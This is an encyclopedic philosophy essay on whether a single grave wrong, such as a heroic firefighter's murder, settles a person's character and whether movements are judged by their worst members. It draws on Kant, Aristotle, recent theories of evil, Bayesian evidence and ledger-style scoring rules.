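# Judging people by their worst act and groups by their worst members

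## What is judged when a person or a group is called bad

A moral judgement can be about a single act ("that was wrong"), a trait ("she is dishonest") or a whole person ("he is a bad man"). An old problem in ethics is whether one gravely wrong act is enough to make someone a bad person, however much good they have also done. A similar problem arises when people judge a movement, a religion or a profession by the worst conduct of any member. Philosophers have argued about both problems, and psychologists have studied how people form such judgements. Courts face the first problem when they sentence an offender with a good record, as do committees deciding whether to take back an honour.

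In April 2012 a reader of AskPhilosophers, a website where academic philosophers answer questions from the public, posed the case of a firefighter who has saved dozens of lives, lives frugally and gives all his spare time to people in need, but commits one murder. The reader accepted that the crime is terrible and calls for punishment, but asked whether people are right to call the man terrible too, "regardless of anything else he might have done". Taliaferro (2012) found this harsh conclusion "quite plausible". He added that people do overlook lesser wrongs in exemplary lives, and that it would be small-minded to hold Martin Luther King's infidelities, or the plagiarism in his dissertation, against the man who led the civil rights movement. He thought the judgment would be different if King had burned dozens of innocent people for entertainment. Cases are hard to judge when both the good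 and the wrong are large.

A similar example for groups is a political movement with many thousands of supporters and no membership list. One supporter commits a murder and announces that he did it for the cause. He is an extreme member, someone whose conduct is far outside what is usual in the group. Opponents take the murder as proof of what the movement is really like, while supporters insist that it reflects only on the killer.

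### Four questions about the firefighter

Someone who calls the firefighter bad may be judging how wrong his act was, how far he is to blame for it, what his character is like, or how others should now treat him, and these judgments can differ.

The wrongness of the murder does not depend on the rescues. Silverstein (2006), answering another reader of the same website, argued that an act's moral worth depends only on the act itself and the agent's reasons for it. A stranger with no record of any kind who killed the same victim for the same reasons would have acted just as wrongly.

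Blame depends on what the agent knew, intended and controlled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be blameworthy for it. Aristotle distinguishes four kinds of harm in Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Harm that nobody could reasonably have expected is a misfortune. Harm that the agent could have expected, but that involves no vice, is a mistake. Harm done knowingly but without deliberation, as in anger, is an act of injustice, and harm done from deliberate choice is an act of injustice by an unjust person. The word "murder" excludes misfortune and mistake, but it covers acts as different as a firefighter killing in a sudden rage and a firefighter spending months planning a poisoning.

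The firefighter's good record may even count against him. Taliaferro suggests that people might think him worse than a gang member who did the same thing, because a man who has shown such respect for human life should know better. That is a good reason to blame him more, but a weaker reason to think his character worse, since his earlier respect for life was presumably real.

Character here means a person's lasting dispositions to act, feel and be moved in morally relevant ways. Aristotle denied that an act directly reveals a person's character. He wrote that "someone is not a thief, although he stole", and that a man who commits adultery out of passion, without deliberate choice, acts unjustly without being unjust. By that standard the firefighter who killed in a rage may not be an unjust man, while the poisoner is one. In an example from Silverstein, John kills Mary in a fit of rage, serves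 his sentence and then devotes his life to her cause, protecting endangered species, which he had never much cared about. The killing remains just as wrong, but Silverstein holds that the judgement of John's character should change.

Ordinary people also judge acts and persons separately, at least in some cases, and may think worse of the person whose act they consider less wrong. Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), in *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*, asked 273 adults about a man who learns that his girlfriend has been unfaithful and beats up either her or her cat. Each participant read one version and rated either the act or the man on scales from 0 to 100. Participants rated beating the girlfriend as the worse act (80 against 73) but beating the cat as the sign of worse character (61 against 51). The difference between the acts was modest and only just statistically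 significant, but an earlier study, in which 68 students compared the two men side by side, produced the same reversal.

How others should treat the firefighter is a separate question. They might imprison him, stop trusting him, take back his medals or forgive him. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two senses of responsibility, attributability and accountability. Levy explains in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* that people are responsible for an act in the first sense if it expresses who they are and where they stand on questions of value. They are responsible in the second sense if others may fairly sanction them for it. Watson thought that accountability raises issues of fairness that attributability does not. A killer's cruelty may be fully his own, but a squalid upbringing may have made it overwhelmingly hard for him to learn respect for the standards he broke, which could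 be a reason to moderate the response. Some philosophers, known as attributionists, reject this distinction and hold that once an act reflects the agent's own judgements, blame needs no further condition.

The right treatment also depends on who is responding. It may be right for a court to imprison the firefighter and for his sister to keep visiting him. R. Jay Wallace argues that people who have done the same wrong and never repented lack the standing to blame others for it.

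Judgments of character matter in practice because people rely on them when considering the most severe penalties. In *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments*, Wheat and Goodwin (2025) had 238 American undergraduates each read 15 descriptions of offences, drawn from a set that ranged from accidentally taking someone's umbrella to malicious murder. The students' ratings of how immoral the act was and how immoral the person was both predicted how severely they wanted to punish the offender. When the researchers took both ratings into account, only the rating of the person predicted support for the death penalty and doubts that the offender could be rehabilitated. These are correlations, and Wheat and Goodwin could not rule out that some students chose a penalty first and then judged the person to match.

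### Evidence and verdict

A murder could dominate the judgement of the firefighter in two ways. It could be evidence of dispositions that the rescues had hidden or never tested. Tannenbaum and colleagues trace this idea to David Hume, who thought that people know one another's characters imperfectly and treat acts as signals of them. The murder could also be a verdict that fixes his standing whatever else is true of him. The reader whom Silverstein answered had the verdict in mind when asking whether a crime's weight "is absolute regardless of peripheral acts".

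An observer who already knew every disposition the firefighter has would learn nothing from the murder, so it would no longer matter to this observer if it matters only as evidence. If it matters as a verdict, it would count as much as ever, because the firefighter is still a man who murdered someone. Forty blameless years would likewise weaken the murder as evidence of what he is like now but leave the verdict unchanged.

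The two claims also call for different replies. A critic who disputes the evidence has to show that a single act is a poor guide to character, which is partly a factual matter. Disputing the verdict takes a moral argument about what a person's standing should depend on, which statistics can't provide.

Both readings also apply to the movement. As evidence, the murder might indicate that many other supporters approve of killing, or that the movement's ideas encourage it. As a verdict, it would count against all the supporters, including those who share only the cause with the killer. That would make sense only if the act belonged in some way to the group as well as to the man. Whether an act can belong to a group depends on what sort of group it is.

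### Kinds of group

| Kind of group | What joins its members | Can it decide as a body? | Can it expel someone? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Rules, offices and formal membership | Yes, by vote or through its officers | Yes, by a set procedure | A city fire department |
| Close-knit circle | Personal acquaintance | Informally, by talking things over | In effect, by shunning | Colleagues who spend their free time together |
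| Movement | A shared cause | No, though organisations inside it can | No | The killer's fellow supporters |
| Social category | A shared characteristic | No | No | Everyone over the age of 75 |

Movements and social categories are both diffuse groups. A label, a belief or a cause links their members, but the groups have no procedure for making decisions or for admitting and expelling people. Philosophers often make their main distinction between organisations and all other groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) credits Peter French with the usual terms. For French, an aggregate is "merely a collection of people", while a conglomerate has an identity beyond that of its present members, as a fire department does when it outlasts everyone who now works there. French looks for three features in a conglomerate: a mechanism for choosing a course of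 action, standards of conduct that it enforces on its members and that are stricter than those for outsiders, and defined roles that carry powers.

Many groups fall between these types. A mob has no procedures, yet its members act together. Virginia Held discusses strangers who watch a beating that they could have stopped by organising themselves, and philosophers still dispute whether members of such loose groups share any blame. Movements usually combine several types of group, and one movement may contain a registered charity with a board, a few circles of close friends, and thousands of people who once signed a petition. If the killer sat on the charity's board, his crime raises questions about the charity that it would not raise if he had only signed the petition.

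Most people seem to recognise roughly these types without any theory. In *Varieties of groups and the perception of group entitativity* (2000), Lickel and colleagues asked participants in the United States and Poland to rate and sort 40 groups, and four clusters emerged: intimacy groups, task groups, social categories and loose associations. Entitativity is the degree to which people see a collection as a single coherent unit.

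### Bayes's rule

Where a worst act serves as evidence, probability theory provides a rule for how far it should move anyone's opinion. The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 on winning has 7 chances in 12 of winning and 5 in 12 of losing. Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, then says:

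new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The old odds often come from a base rate, which is how common something is in a population.

*Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example based on American deaths in 2000. About 275 million people were alive in the United States when the year began, and about 2.4 million of them died before it ended. The base rate of death for a randomly chosen American was therefore a little under 1 percent, or odds of about 1 to 114. Learning that the person was 75 or older raises those odds, because 57 percent of those who died were that old, compared with only 5.6 percent of those who survived. The likelihood ratio is 57 divided by 5.6, or about 10. Multiplying the original odds by 10 gives roughly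 1 to 11, or about an 8 percent chance of death.

The person's age is strong evidence, since it multiplies the odds of death by ten, but the person most probably survived because so few people died that year. If half the population had died, the same likelihood ratio would have raised the odds from even to 10 to 1, a chance of about 91 percent. People can also easily confuse the share of the dead who were old (57 percent) with the share of the old who died (8 percent).

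An act is diagnostic when one kind of person is much more likely to do it than another, which means its likelihood ratio is far from 1. A rare act need not be diagnostic. If good and bad people are equally unlikely to do it, its ratio is 1 and it doesn't change the odds that the person is bad, however shocking it is. In the study of the 68 students, participants thought that beating a cat was the less common act, but those who thought it especially rare did not judge the cat-beater's character more harshly than the others did.

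With several pieces of evidence, one multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn, provided that the pieces are independent both if the claim is true and if it is false. The firefighter's rescues can therefore go into the same calculation as the murder he committed. But if the murder is treated as a verdict, the rule doesn't apply, because nobody is using the act to estimate anything.

### Four views of the individual

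An overall judgement is a single verdict on a whole person, as good, bad or in between. Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, names three accounts of how such a judgement should treat a mixed record. On the impurity conception, enough seriously wrong conduct makes a person bad whatever good they also do. On the averaging conception, good and bad conduct are weighed together, like marks in a grade average. The consistency conception implies that someone who would act very well in many situations and very badly in many others is neither good, bad nor in between. A fourth view, close to what Silverstein says about John, is that others should condemn the act without reservation but leave their judgement of the person open to change.

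## The view that one grave wrong can settle a person's character

If the impurity conception is right, the firefighter's murder makes him a bad man and no number of rescues can change that. People who hold this view can agree that the rescues were good and took courage, but they think the murder shows something about him that the rescues cannot offset. Immanuel Kant argued that a knowingly wrong act rests on a principle that governs the whole person. Another argument starts from the idea that good people have to be reliable. In recent work on evil people, some philosophers hold that extreme vice is enough to make someone evil, even if they have some virtues.

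### Kant on the principle behind an act

Kant set out his argument in 1793, in the first part of *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*. It depends on his idea of a maxim, a rule that a person freely adopts for their own conduct. A shopkeeper who never overcharges may be acting on the maxim "I will be honest because it is my duty" or "I will be honest as long as it is good for trade". On most days the two maxims lead to the same behaviour.

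Suppose the firefighter poisons his uncle to inherit a house. Kant thinks people call someone evil because his acts allow them to infer evil maxims, not simply because the acts break the moral law. But nobody can observe another person's maxims, or always observe their own, so experience never makes the judgement certain. Kant concludes that calling anyone evil requires an inference that does not rest on experience. It starts from several acts that the person knew to be wrong, or even from one, such as the poisoning. It then moves to an evil maxim behind the act, and from there to a more basic maxim that underlies all the person's evil maxims.

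Kant's account of free action is meant to support this inference. On that account, an incentive such as the wish for a house moves a free person to act only if he has made it his rule to act on it. The moral law is also an incentive, and everyone feels it. If the law does not determine what the firefighter does, he must have made it his rule to act on some contrary incentive, and therefore to depart from the law.

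Kant argues that a person's character must be either good or evil, never neutral. He represents a good will as +a. If the moral law did not motivate people, a will that failed to follow it would merely lack goodness, and its value would be 0. Since the law does motivate people, they can fail to follow it only if something in their will opposes it, which makes the value −a.

Kant also denies that anyone can be good in some respects and evil in others. The moral law is a single law that applies everywhere, so a person who adopts it adopts it for every situation. Someone who follows it except when a house is at stake has adopted a different rule, which is to do his duty unless he would lose too much by it. Everyone cares about both duty and their own happiness, and Kant thinks good and evil people differ in which of the two they make a condition of the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's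 *Immanuel Kant* points out that a person who puts self-interest first still accepts moral requirements, as long as they fit with what he wants.

On this account, the rescues could be real and still not count in the firefighter's favour. A man who puts his own happiness first may do his duty for decades if he enjoys danger and gratitude, and nobody watching could tell him from a man who puts duty first. Kant's example is someone who tells the truth because keeping lies consistent is tiring. When duty and self-interest conflicted, the firefighter chose the house, and Kant would take this to show that the firefighter had put self-interest first all along.

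But this argument applies to almost everyone. A commuter who knowingly dodges a fare has also put his own interest above the law. Kant accepts this. He thinks that even the best human beings are evil by nature, and that many people with clear consciences have simply been lucky in their temperament, their upbringing and the temptations they never faced. So the neighbours who condemn the firefighter are evil too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Evil* (2013), most philosophers find Kant's theory disappointing because it does not pick out the worst people. On his theory, someone who tells the truth only to gain a good reputation seems to have as evil a will as someone who tortures for pleasure.

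The step from one act to the whole person is also doubtful, partly because of distinctions Kant draws between three grades of corruption. Frail people adopt the moral law but are too weak to follow it. Others do the right thing partly for the wrong reasons, which Kant calls impurity, in a sense unrelated to the impurity conception. Wicked people put self-love above the moral law. If frailty is possible, a man can knowingly do wrong even though he ranks duty above self-interest, and Kant even allows that a frail person's will may be good in general. A firefighter who kills in a rage and is horrified a minute later looks frail. It is much harder to call the poisoner frail, because the poisoner would have had to be weak every day for months.

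### Goodness and reliability

The argument from reliability does not depend on Kant's theory of the will. Suppose a friend keeps your secrets for twenty years and then sells one to a newspaper. Her years of loyalty were worth something, but a fully reliable friend would have refused the money, so you now know that she was not fully reliable. If she would have taken the same offer in any earlier year, she was not fully reliable then either.

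Philip Pettit, in *Restating the claims* (2018), holds that attachment, virtue and respect all make robust demands, and that providing them is different from making it likely that someone will receive care, truth or restraint. A friend, for example, must be someone who would still care about you if circumstances changed, for instance if caring became a burden. A person who looks after you only because it happens to suit them may provide just as much care and still not be your friend.

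A bad person, by contrast, doesn't have to act badly in every situation. Most traitors keep most of their promises, and a man can be treacherous without betraying every friend he has. A single betrayal refutes the claim "She would keep faith in every ordinary situation." It also proves the claim "There is an ordinary situation in which she would betray a friend," which no number of kept secrets can disprove. If being good requires the first claim to be true and being bad requires only the second, one grave wrong is enough to show that someone is bad, however long their good record is.

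The argument depends on what counts as an ordinary situation. Almost anyone would give up a secret under torture, and few people would conclude that they were bad friends. If goodness meant holding out in every situation, nobody would be good. The argument must therefore be limited to situations in which people can fairly expect one another to resist doing wrong. The poisoner fails by this standard, since the wish for a house is a common temptation and he had months to change his mind. The man who killed in a rage is a harder case, because it matters what provoked him. Many people would exclude his situation if he had caught someone torturing his child, but not if a driver had taken his parking space.

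Someone can also fall short of full reliability without being bad. The friend who sold the secret may be neither a good friend nor a bad one. A defender of the argument from reliability therefore has to add that some standards are so basic that anyone who falls short of them is bad. This is plausible for a standard such as not killing people for their property, but implausible for never telling a lie. With this addition, the argument can explain why only grave wrongs settle a person's character, which Kant's argument cannot do.

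A single failure is also weaker evidence about a person's past than it first seems. A friend who was incorruptible for nineteen years and then became addicted to gambling may really have been reliable for those nineteen years. Failing in one respect also doesn't show that someone was unreliable in another. The firefighter went into burning buildings whenever he had to, and the murder is no evidence that he could have been induced to stay out.

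### Extreme vice and evil people

Philosophers who write about evil people have argued more directly about whether good qualities can save someone from the worst verdict. They reserve the word "evil" for the most despicable people, so it is a stronger term than "bad". Haybron, in *Consistency of character and the character of evil*, distinguishes two ways of defining it. On an extremity view, people are evil if they have a certain vice, or a narrow cluster of vices, to an extreme degree. On a consistency view, which Haybron defends, evil people are thoroughly vicious and have no "good side". Morality moves them little or not at all, and they lack even modest redeeming qualities. (This is a view about who is evil, and it differs from Vranas's consistency conception, which concerns people who are neither good nor bad.)

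Todd Calder objects to Haybron's view with the case of Bob, who loves torturing children and does it frequently. Bob also shows genuine compassion for the elderly, perhaps by volunteering regularly at a care home. Since he has a good side, Haybron's view implies that he is not evil. But most people would say that torturing children for fun is enough to make him evil.

Barry's *Extremity of Vice and the Character of Evil* defends an extremity view and takes from Thomas Hurka two ways of measuring how extreme a vice is. One is its intensity, or how strongly it moves a person to act, and the other is how bad its object is. Malevolence has a worse object than rudeness, because a malevolent person wants to harm people who do not deserve it, while a rude person wants only to offend them. Barry thinks that evil people probably have vices that are extreme in both ways. A man with an overwhelming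 urge to be rude is not evil, and probably neither is one whose malice never moves him to do anything.

Barry argues against Haybron by imagining the most vicious person possible, with no redeeming qualities, who then becomes slightly more honest or patient. On a strict consistency view, he would stop being evil, which Barry finds absurd. A saint likewise does not stop being a saint by becoming a little impatient. Barry also argues that hardly anyone lacks virtue altogether, so Haybron's standard would make evil people little more than a theoretical possibility. Fricker (2007) took a similar position when she answered a question about Hitler on AskPhilosophers. She thought people can call him unequivocally bad even if he was sometimes kind, but she rejected as a "moralistic fiction" the idea that people are secretly good or bad through and through.

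One of Haybron's examples, Tony Soprano, is closer to the firefighter. Soprano, the gangster in the television series, murders and cheats, but he loves his daughter and sometimes regrets what he does. Haybron argues that he is not evil, partly because decent people are sometimes disappointed in him, and nobody expects better of an evil man. Barry replies that Soprano's decent acts may make him worse, because they show that he could have acted better. But Barry allows that even Soprano's modest virtues might make up for enough of his viciousness to keep him from being evil.

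The firefighter's virtues are far from modest, which is a problem for Barry. He holds that extreme vice is enough to make someone evil, the worst sort of person, and that extreme virtue is enough to make someone a saint, the best sort. If the firefighter had both, he would be the best and the worst sort of person at once, which is impossible. Barry could answer that the kindness of anyone so cruel must be modest at best, as he says of a man who is kind to his fellow citizens and cruel to foreigners. But this is hard to believe of someone who repeatedly risked his life for strangers. Barry's view fits Bob much better, because an afternoon at a care home is minor compared with the torture of children.

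Barry says that a person is evil only if nobody could be a morally worse sort of person. By that definition the firefighter probably isn't evil, because it is easy to imagine someone worse than a man who has killed once for a house. So Barry's arguments support the impurity conception at most by analogy. If a little virtue cannot stop someone from being evil, perhaps it cannot stop someone from being bad either.

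### Regular wrongdoing and dispositions

Bob often tortures children, while the firefighter killed once. Whether one act could be enough to make someone evil depends partly on whether being evil means regularly doing, feeling or wanting certain things, or being disposed to.

On regularity accounts, evil people frequently have evil-making properties, which may be actions, feelings or motives. John Kekes, who concentrates on actions, calls people evil when they are "regular sources of evil". It makes sense to reserve the strongest condemnation for such people, but a single murder would never be enough to make someone evil. Luke Russell thinks it is a mistake to require regularity and gives the example of a brooding spree killer, who plans and fantasises about an attack for a long time and then commits all her evil acts at once or in a few bursts. She seems to be an evil person even though she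 rarely does evil.

A defender of regularity could reply that the killer's hateful feelings and desires were regular even though her actions were not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an evil person stranded on a desert island. After many years without potential victims, she is too busy surviving to feel hatred or want to hurt anyone. But she still seems evil if those feelings and desires would return as soon as a potential victim came ashore.

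Dispositional accounts handle both examples. A person may have a disposition to do evil without ever doing any, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. But evil people are supposed to be rare, and Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience suggest that most people would do terrible things under pressure from an authority. Russell therefore adds two restrictions. The disposition must be strong enough to make evil acts very likely. It must also show itself in conditions that favour autonomy, where people can do what they truly want and nobody is deceiving, threatening, coercing or pressing them.

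Calder doubts that the second restriction helps. Milgram's participants were mostly surprised and distressed, and they might have refused to take part again. If so, they never had a strong disposition to do evil, and Russell does not need the condition about autonomy to exclude them. If some would have willingly taken part again, perhaps they were evil. Calder also questions the assumption that ordinary people would not be evil even in a place like Nazi Germany. They might become evil there, which would be a reason to be wary of such places.

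On Calder's own account, a person is evil if they have a regular propensity to want serious harm to others for an unworthy goal. A goal is unworthy if reaching it and causing the harm would together be worse than doing neither. The poisoner's goal is clearly unworthy, since a world in which he has the house and his uncle is dead is worse than one in which he doesn't have the house and his uncle is alive.

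| Account | What makes a person evil | What one murder shows | The firefighter who poisoned his uncle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kekes | Doing evil regularly | One evil act, which is too few | Not evil |
| Calder | A regular propensity to want serious harm for an unworthy goal | That he wanted such harm at least once | Evil only if he is prone to such desires, and not just towards his uncle |
| Russell | A strong disposition to do evil in conditions that favour autonomy | A sign of the disposition, if he acted freely | Evil only if he would be very likely to do evil again in such conditions |
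| Barry | Extreme vices | A sign of such vices, depending on how and why he killed | Probably not evil, since he could be much worse |
| Haybron | Having no good side | That he has a bad side | Not evil |

None of these philosophers thinks the murder itself makes the firefighter evil. Those who look to dispositions treat it as evidence of an evil disposition, but this evidence can mislead because a person could do one evil thing without being evil. A person could also be evil without having harmed anyone.

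The circumstances of a killing may reveal more about the killer's character than the killing itself. Barry discusses Robert Alton Harris, who stole a car from two sixteen-year-old boys and shot them both dead. Harris then ate the boys' hamburgers, laughed at his brother for feeling sick, and suggested that they dress up as police officers and tell the parents. Barry sees extreme callousness and sadism in these details. He thinks shame, regret and remorse are inconsistent with an evil character, so it would matter a great deal how the firefighter felt about his uncle's death. These theories give people a reason to treat a terrible act as evidence about character, but they do not support a verdict that would stand whatever else was true of the person.

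### Aristotle's thief

Aristotle says a man can steal from passion without being a thief, which is an obvious objection to judging anyone by one act. He adds in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that when someone acts in anger, the person who provoked them started the trouble. Angry people act because they think someone has wronged them, and the two sides then dispute who was in the right.

A defender's best answer comes from the same book, where Aristotle does hold it against a person if they do harm by deliberate choice, and doesn't require them to have done so more than once. His example of the thief therefore limits the view to wrongs that people choose, and he seems to agree with it within that limit.

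His explanation of how people become unjust complicates the poisoner's case. In Book 3 he says that dispositions come from repeated activity, as athletes train by practising, and that people make themselves unjust by doing things like cheating. He adds in Book 5 that wounding someone or handing over a bribe is easy, but doing so from a settled state of character is not. The firefighter has spent decades saving lives, though he may have practised injustice elsewhere, through years of unnoticed petty fraud or cruelty at home. If an investigation found nothing of the kind, we would have some reason to doubt that even a planned murder came from a settled vice.

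A defender might also deny that passion is an excuse. Character includes dispositions to feel as well as to choose, so a man who becomes angry enough to kill over a parking space has something badly wrong with his character. Aristotle has in mind passions that are "necessary or natural to man", and such rage may not be one of them.

Ordinary language also seems to favour the defender, since we call someone a murderer after one murder but don't call someone a liar after one lie. But "liar" usually describes a habit, while "murderer" refers to something a person did. The firefighter is certainly a murderer, but showing that he has a murderous character takes a further argument.

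### Degrees and change

The impurity conception still allows for degrees of badness. The poisoner and Harris may both be bad men, and Harris the worse. But the view needs a line between enough serious wrongdoing to make someone bad and not quite enough. Two people with equally heroic records could then commit crimes that differ only slightly in gravity, and one would be a bad person while the other remained a good one. Barry makes a similar complaint against Haybron, that a slight change in someone's character should not transform the judgement of it. Barry faces the same difficulty over how extreme a vice has to be, and Kant avoids it only by counting every knowing wrong as enough.

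The judgement can change over time only if the murder settles what the firefighter's dispositions were when he killed, rather than what kind of life he has led. Some philosophers make resistance to change part of the definition of an evil person. Russell describes evil people as nearly beyond reform, and Barry takes a similar view in later work. Calder disagrees, comparing two people with a disposition to do evil. Darlene's disposition is firmly fixed and she does little to resist it, while Geoff's could easily change because he is capricious, unprincipled and indifferent to whether he has it. Calder sees no clear reason to call Darlene evil and not Geoff.

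Kant is strict about what one act reveals, but he insists that evil people can become good. He argues that everyone has a duty to become better, so everyone must be able to. He thinks becoming good takes a revolution in a person's most basic maxim, not just better habits. Other people would see only a slow reform of conduct, which a change of habits could also produce. The firefighter could become a good man in prison, but neither he nor anyone else could be certain that he had.

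## The view that the whole record should be weighed

On Kant's account, the firefighter's rescues cannot improve the judgement that the poisoning supports. People who find this unfair can reply that the rescues were his acts too. They think a judgement of a whole person should give each of the person's acts its proper weight. Vranas's averaging conception is one version of this view, and different versions can lead to different judgements of the same man.

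One argument for weighing the whole record is that the rescues are also evidence of the firefighter's character. Anyone who applies Bayes's rule to the murder alone is estimating the character of a murderer about whom they know nothing else.

Another argument, based on desert, is that if a wrong can make someone deserve worse, a sacrifice should be able to make him deserve better. Hessick, in *Why Are Only Bad Acts Good Sentencing Factors?* (2008), quotes the philosopher Alan Goldman, who observed that a state trying to match reward and suffering to moral merit could do so fairly only over "entire lifetimes". She also cites Carol and Jordan Steiker, who write of a defendant's "general desert", which depends on his whole life, not only the crime. This argument would hold even if the rescues revealed nothing new about the firefighter's dispositions.

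### Maimonides and the modern ledger

The medieval Jewish philosopher and jurist Maimonides stated this view precisely in the third chapter of his *Laws of Repentance*. He wrote that a person whose merits exceed their sins is righteous, one whose sins exceed their merits is wicked, and one with equal merits and sins is in between. He applied the same test to a whole country, so its standing depends on what all its people have done, not just on what the worst inhabitants have done.

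Maimonides holds that merits and sins are weighed by magnitude rather than number, so one merit can outweigh many sins, and one sin many merits. He adds that only God knows how to weigh them, so he gives human judges no method. He advises people to think of themselves as evenly balanced between merit and sin, with their next act tipping the scale.

Maimonides also limits what good deeds can do. Later in the chapter he lists those who have no share in the world to come, including murderers. He says they can escape this fate by repenting, but does not suggest they can do so by accumulating merits.

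Modern philosophers have used the language of bookkeeping without a God who keeps the books. Jonathan Glover, in *Responsibility* (1970), described blame as a kind of moral accounting, in which people keep an informal balance sheet of someone's actions to assess his moral worth. Michael Zimmerman, in *An Essay on Moral Responsibility* (1988), wrote that to judge someone praiseworthy is to judge that there is a credit in his "ledger of life", and to blame him is to judge that there is a debit. Someone could accept Zimmerman's picture without ever adding up the entries, so an overall judgement of the firefighter also requires a rule for combining them.

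### Four scoring rules

Suppose the firefighter has made 30 rescues, each worth 10 points, and committed one murder, worth −200. These scores are invented, and the example leaves out everything else he has done. Here are four rules someone might use to judge him.

| Rule | Calculation | His score | Verdict | Rescues he would need to count as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Add all the points. Above 0 is good, below 0 is bad. | 300 − 200 = 100 | Good | 21 |
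| Average | Divide the plain sum by the number of acts. At least 5 is good, below 0 is bad. | 100 ÷ 31 = 3.2 | In between | 41 |
| Weighted sum | Triple the points for wrongs, then add. Above 0 is good, below 0 is bad. | 300 − 600 = −300 | Bad | 61 |
| Sum with a limit | Use the plain sum, unless some act scores −150 or worse. Anyone who has done such an act is bad. | Past the limit | Bad | No number is enough |

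People using these rules could agree on everything the firefighter did and how good or bad each act was, and still reach three different verdicts. With 15 rescues, he would be bad under all four rules. With 70, he would be good under every rule except the sum with a limit.

The average and the plain sum disagree here only because the average has a pass mark of 5. If the pass mark were 0, they would always agree on whether someone was good or bad, since dividing a total by the number of acts cannot change its sign. But they could still rank people differently. A clerk who did ten favours worth 6 points each has a total of 60 and an average of 6. The firefighter ranks above the clerk by the plain sum but below the clerk by the average.

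Averaging has odd results. If the firefighter helps a neighbour carry a sofa, a good deed worth 2 points, his average falls from 3.23 to 3.19. His average also depends on how we divide up his acts. If he saved the same 30 people in 15 fires, and we count each fire as one act worth 20 points, his average rises to 6.25 and he counts as a good man. Vranas has a different objection, that averaging would class people whose conduct is both very good and very bad as merely in between.

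The plain sum avoids the sofa problem but creates another. A murderer who had never rescued anyone could count as a good man by carrying 101 sofas. Maimonides's principle that magnitude matters more than number does not rule this out, because small merits still add up. To rule it out, we would have to say that trivial favours earn nothing, or that no quantity of them can match a grave wrong.

### Serious wrongs and important right acts

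The scores also assume that wrongness and rightness come in degrees. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Thomas Hurka argues that although an act either is wrong or isn't, one wrong can be more serious than another, much as someone who is six feet ten is further over six feet than someone who is six feet one. Some Stoics disagreed, holding that all wrongs were equal. On Hurka's view, more serious wrongs call for more guilt and blame. He also thinks that people can make rough numerical comparisons, and that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise.

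The seriousness of a wrong is harder to judge when the same act also does some good. On what Hurka calls the absolute strength view, only the strength of the violated duty matters. On the gap view, we subtract the strength of any duty the act fulfils. Suppose you could save ten people from drowning but save only six because you don't want to miss the start of a television programme. Hurka thinks the gap view is right about this case, because the absolute strength view would make your wrong as serious as saving nobody.

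Hurka is less sure about killing. If a doctor kills one person and uses the organs to save five patients, he doubts that the five lives make the murder much less serious, but he thinks it would be worse to kill one person to save only two. He therefore suggests combining the absolute strength view with the gap view. If killing an innocent person were permissible only to save at least 20 lives, the duty not to kill would be as strong as the duty to save 20. Killing one to save five would then be as serious as failing to save 20 people on the absolute strength view, 15 on the gap view, and 17.5 if the two views have equal weight. Hurka admits that he has no decisive argument against using the gap view for every kind of wrong.

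On the mixed view, using a killing to save five lives makes the killing only an eighth less serious. The lives the firefighter saved in unrelated rescues could hardly make the poisoning less serious. So if those rescues count in his favour, they must count separately, without making the murder less serious.

Philosophers disagree about whether right acts earn credit. Peter Graham argues that rightness has no degrees, because there is often only one right act in a situation, and where there are several they are equally well supported. Hurka replies that we can compare acts from different situations, and that saving ten lives on Monday can be more importantly right than keeping a minor promise on Tuesday.

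Hurka thinks that whether people deserve praise for doing their duty depends on the duty. Nobody deserves praise simply for not killing or lying, since people expect that of one another. But doing a great deal of good can deserve praise even when it is a duty. When we judge a political leader's career, we give more credit for being right about a war than about a minor appointment. F. W. de Klerk had a duty to help end apartheid, but Hurka thinks it was appropriate for him to share the Nobel Peace Prize with Nelson Mandela.

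Hurka adds that credit may require some effort, since someone who saves a hundred lives just by pressing a button may have no reason to feel proud. He also notes that right acts may call for a weaker response than serious wrongs do.

By these standards, the firefighter gets no credit for the decades in which he didn't poison anyone. He gets a lot of credit for the rescues, which took effort and saved lives, even if they were part of his job. Hurka's second qualification is also a reason to prefer the weighted sum to the plain sum, although it doesn't determine whether to multiply wrongs by three or by some other number.

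### Whether rescues can pay for a murder

The main objection to weighing is that enough rescues would offset a murder. Under the plain sum, a firefighter with 60 rescues could murder two people and still count as a good man, with 200 points to spare. This seems wrong partly because he saved different people from the ones he killed. His uncle gained nothing from the rescues, and it is hard to see how they could make up for what the uncle lost.

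The view is about how good a person the firefighter is, not what he is allowed to do, so it does not imply that he may kill his uncle. If credit depends partly on motives, someone who saves people to build up credit for a murder also earns much less of it. But a firefighter who rescued people for good reasons and only later decided to kill would keep his credit.

Giving wrongs more weight does not solve the problem. Tripling their weight raises the number of rescues he needs from 21 to 61, but for any finite weight, some number of rescues would be enough. If the weight were infinite, a single lie would outweigh a lifetime of good deeds. Hardly anyone would then be good, which is close to Kant's conclusion.

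A limit solves the problem for murder, but it has the same sharp line as the impurity conception. If the firefighter has made 15 rescues, a wrong worth −149 would leave him good by one point, while a wrong worth −150 would make him bad. The limit also puts him in the same class as a poisoner who never helped anyone, which weighing was meant to avoid. We could soften the limit by saying that nobody past it can be good, but still using the rest of the record to decide how bad they are. That would make the view very similar to an impurity conception that allows for degrees.

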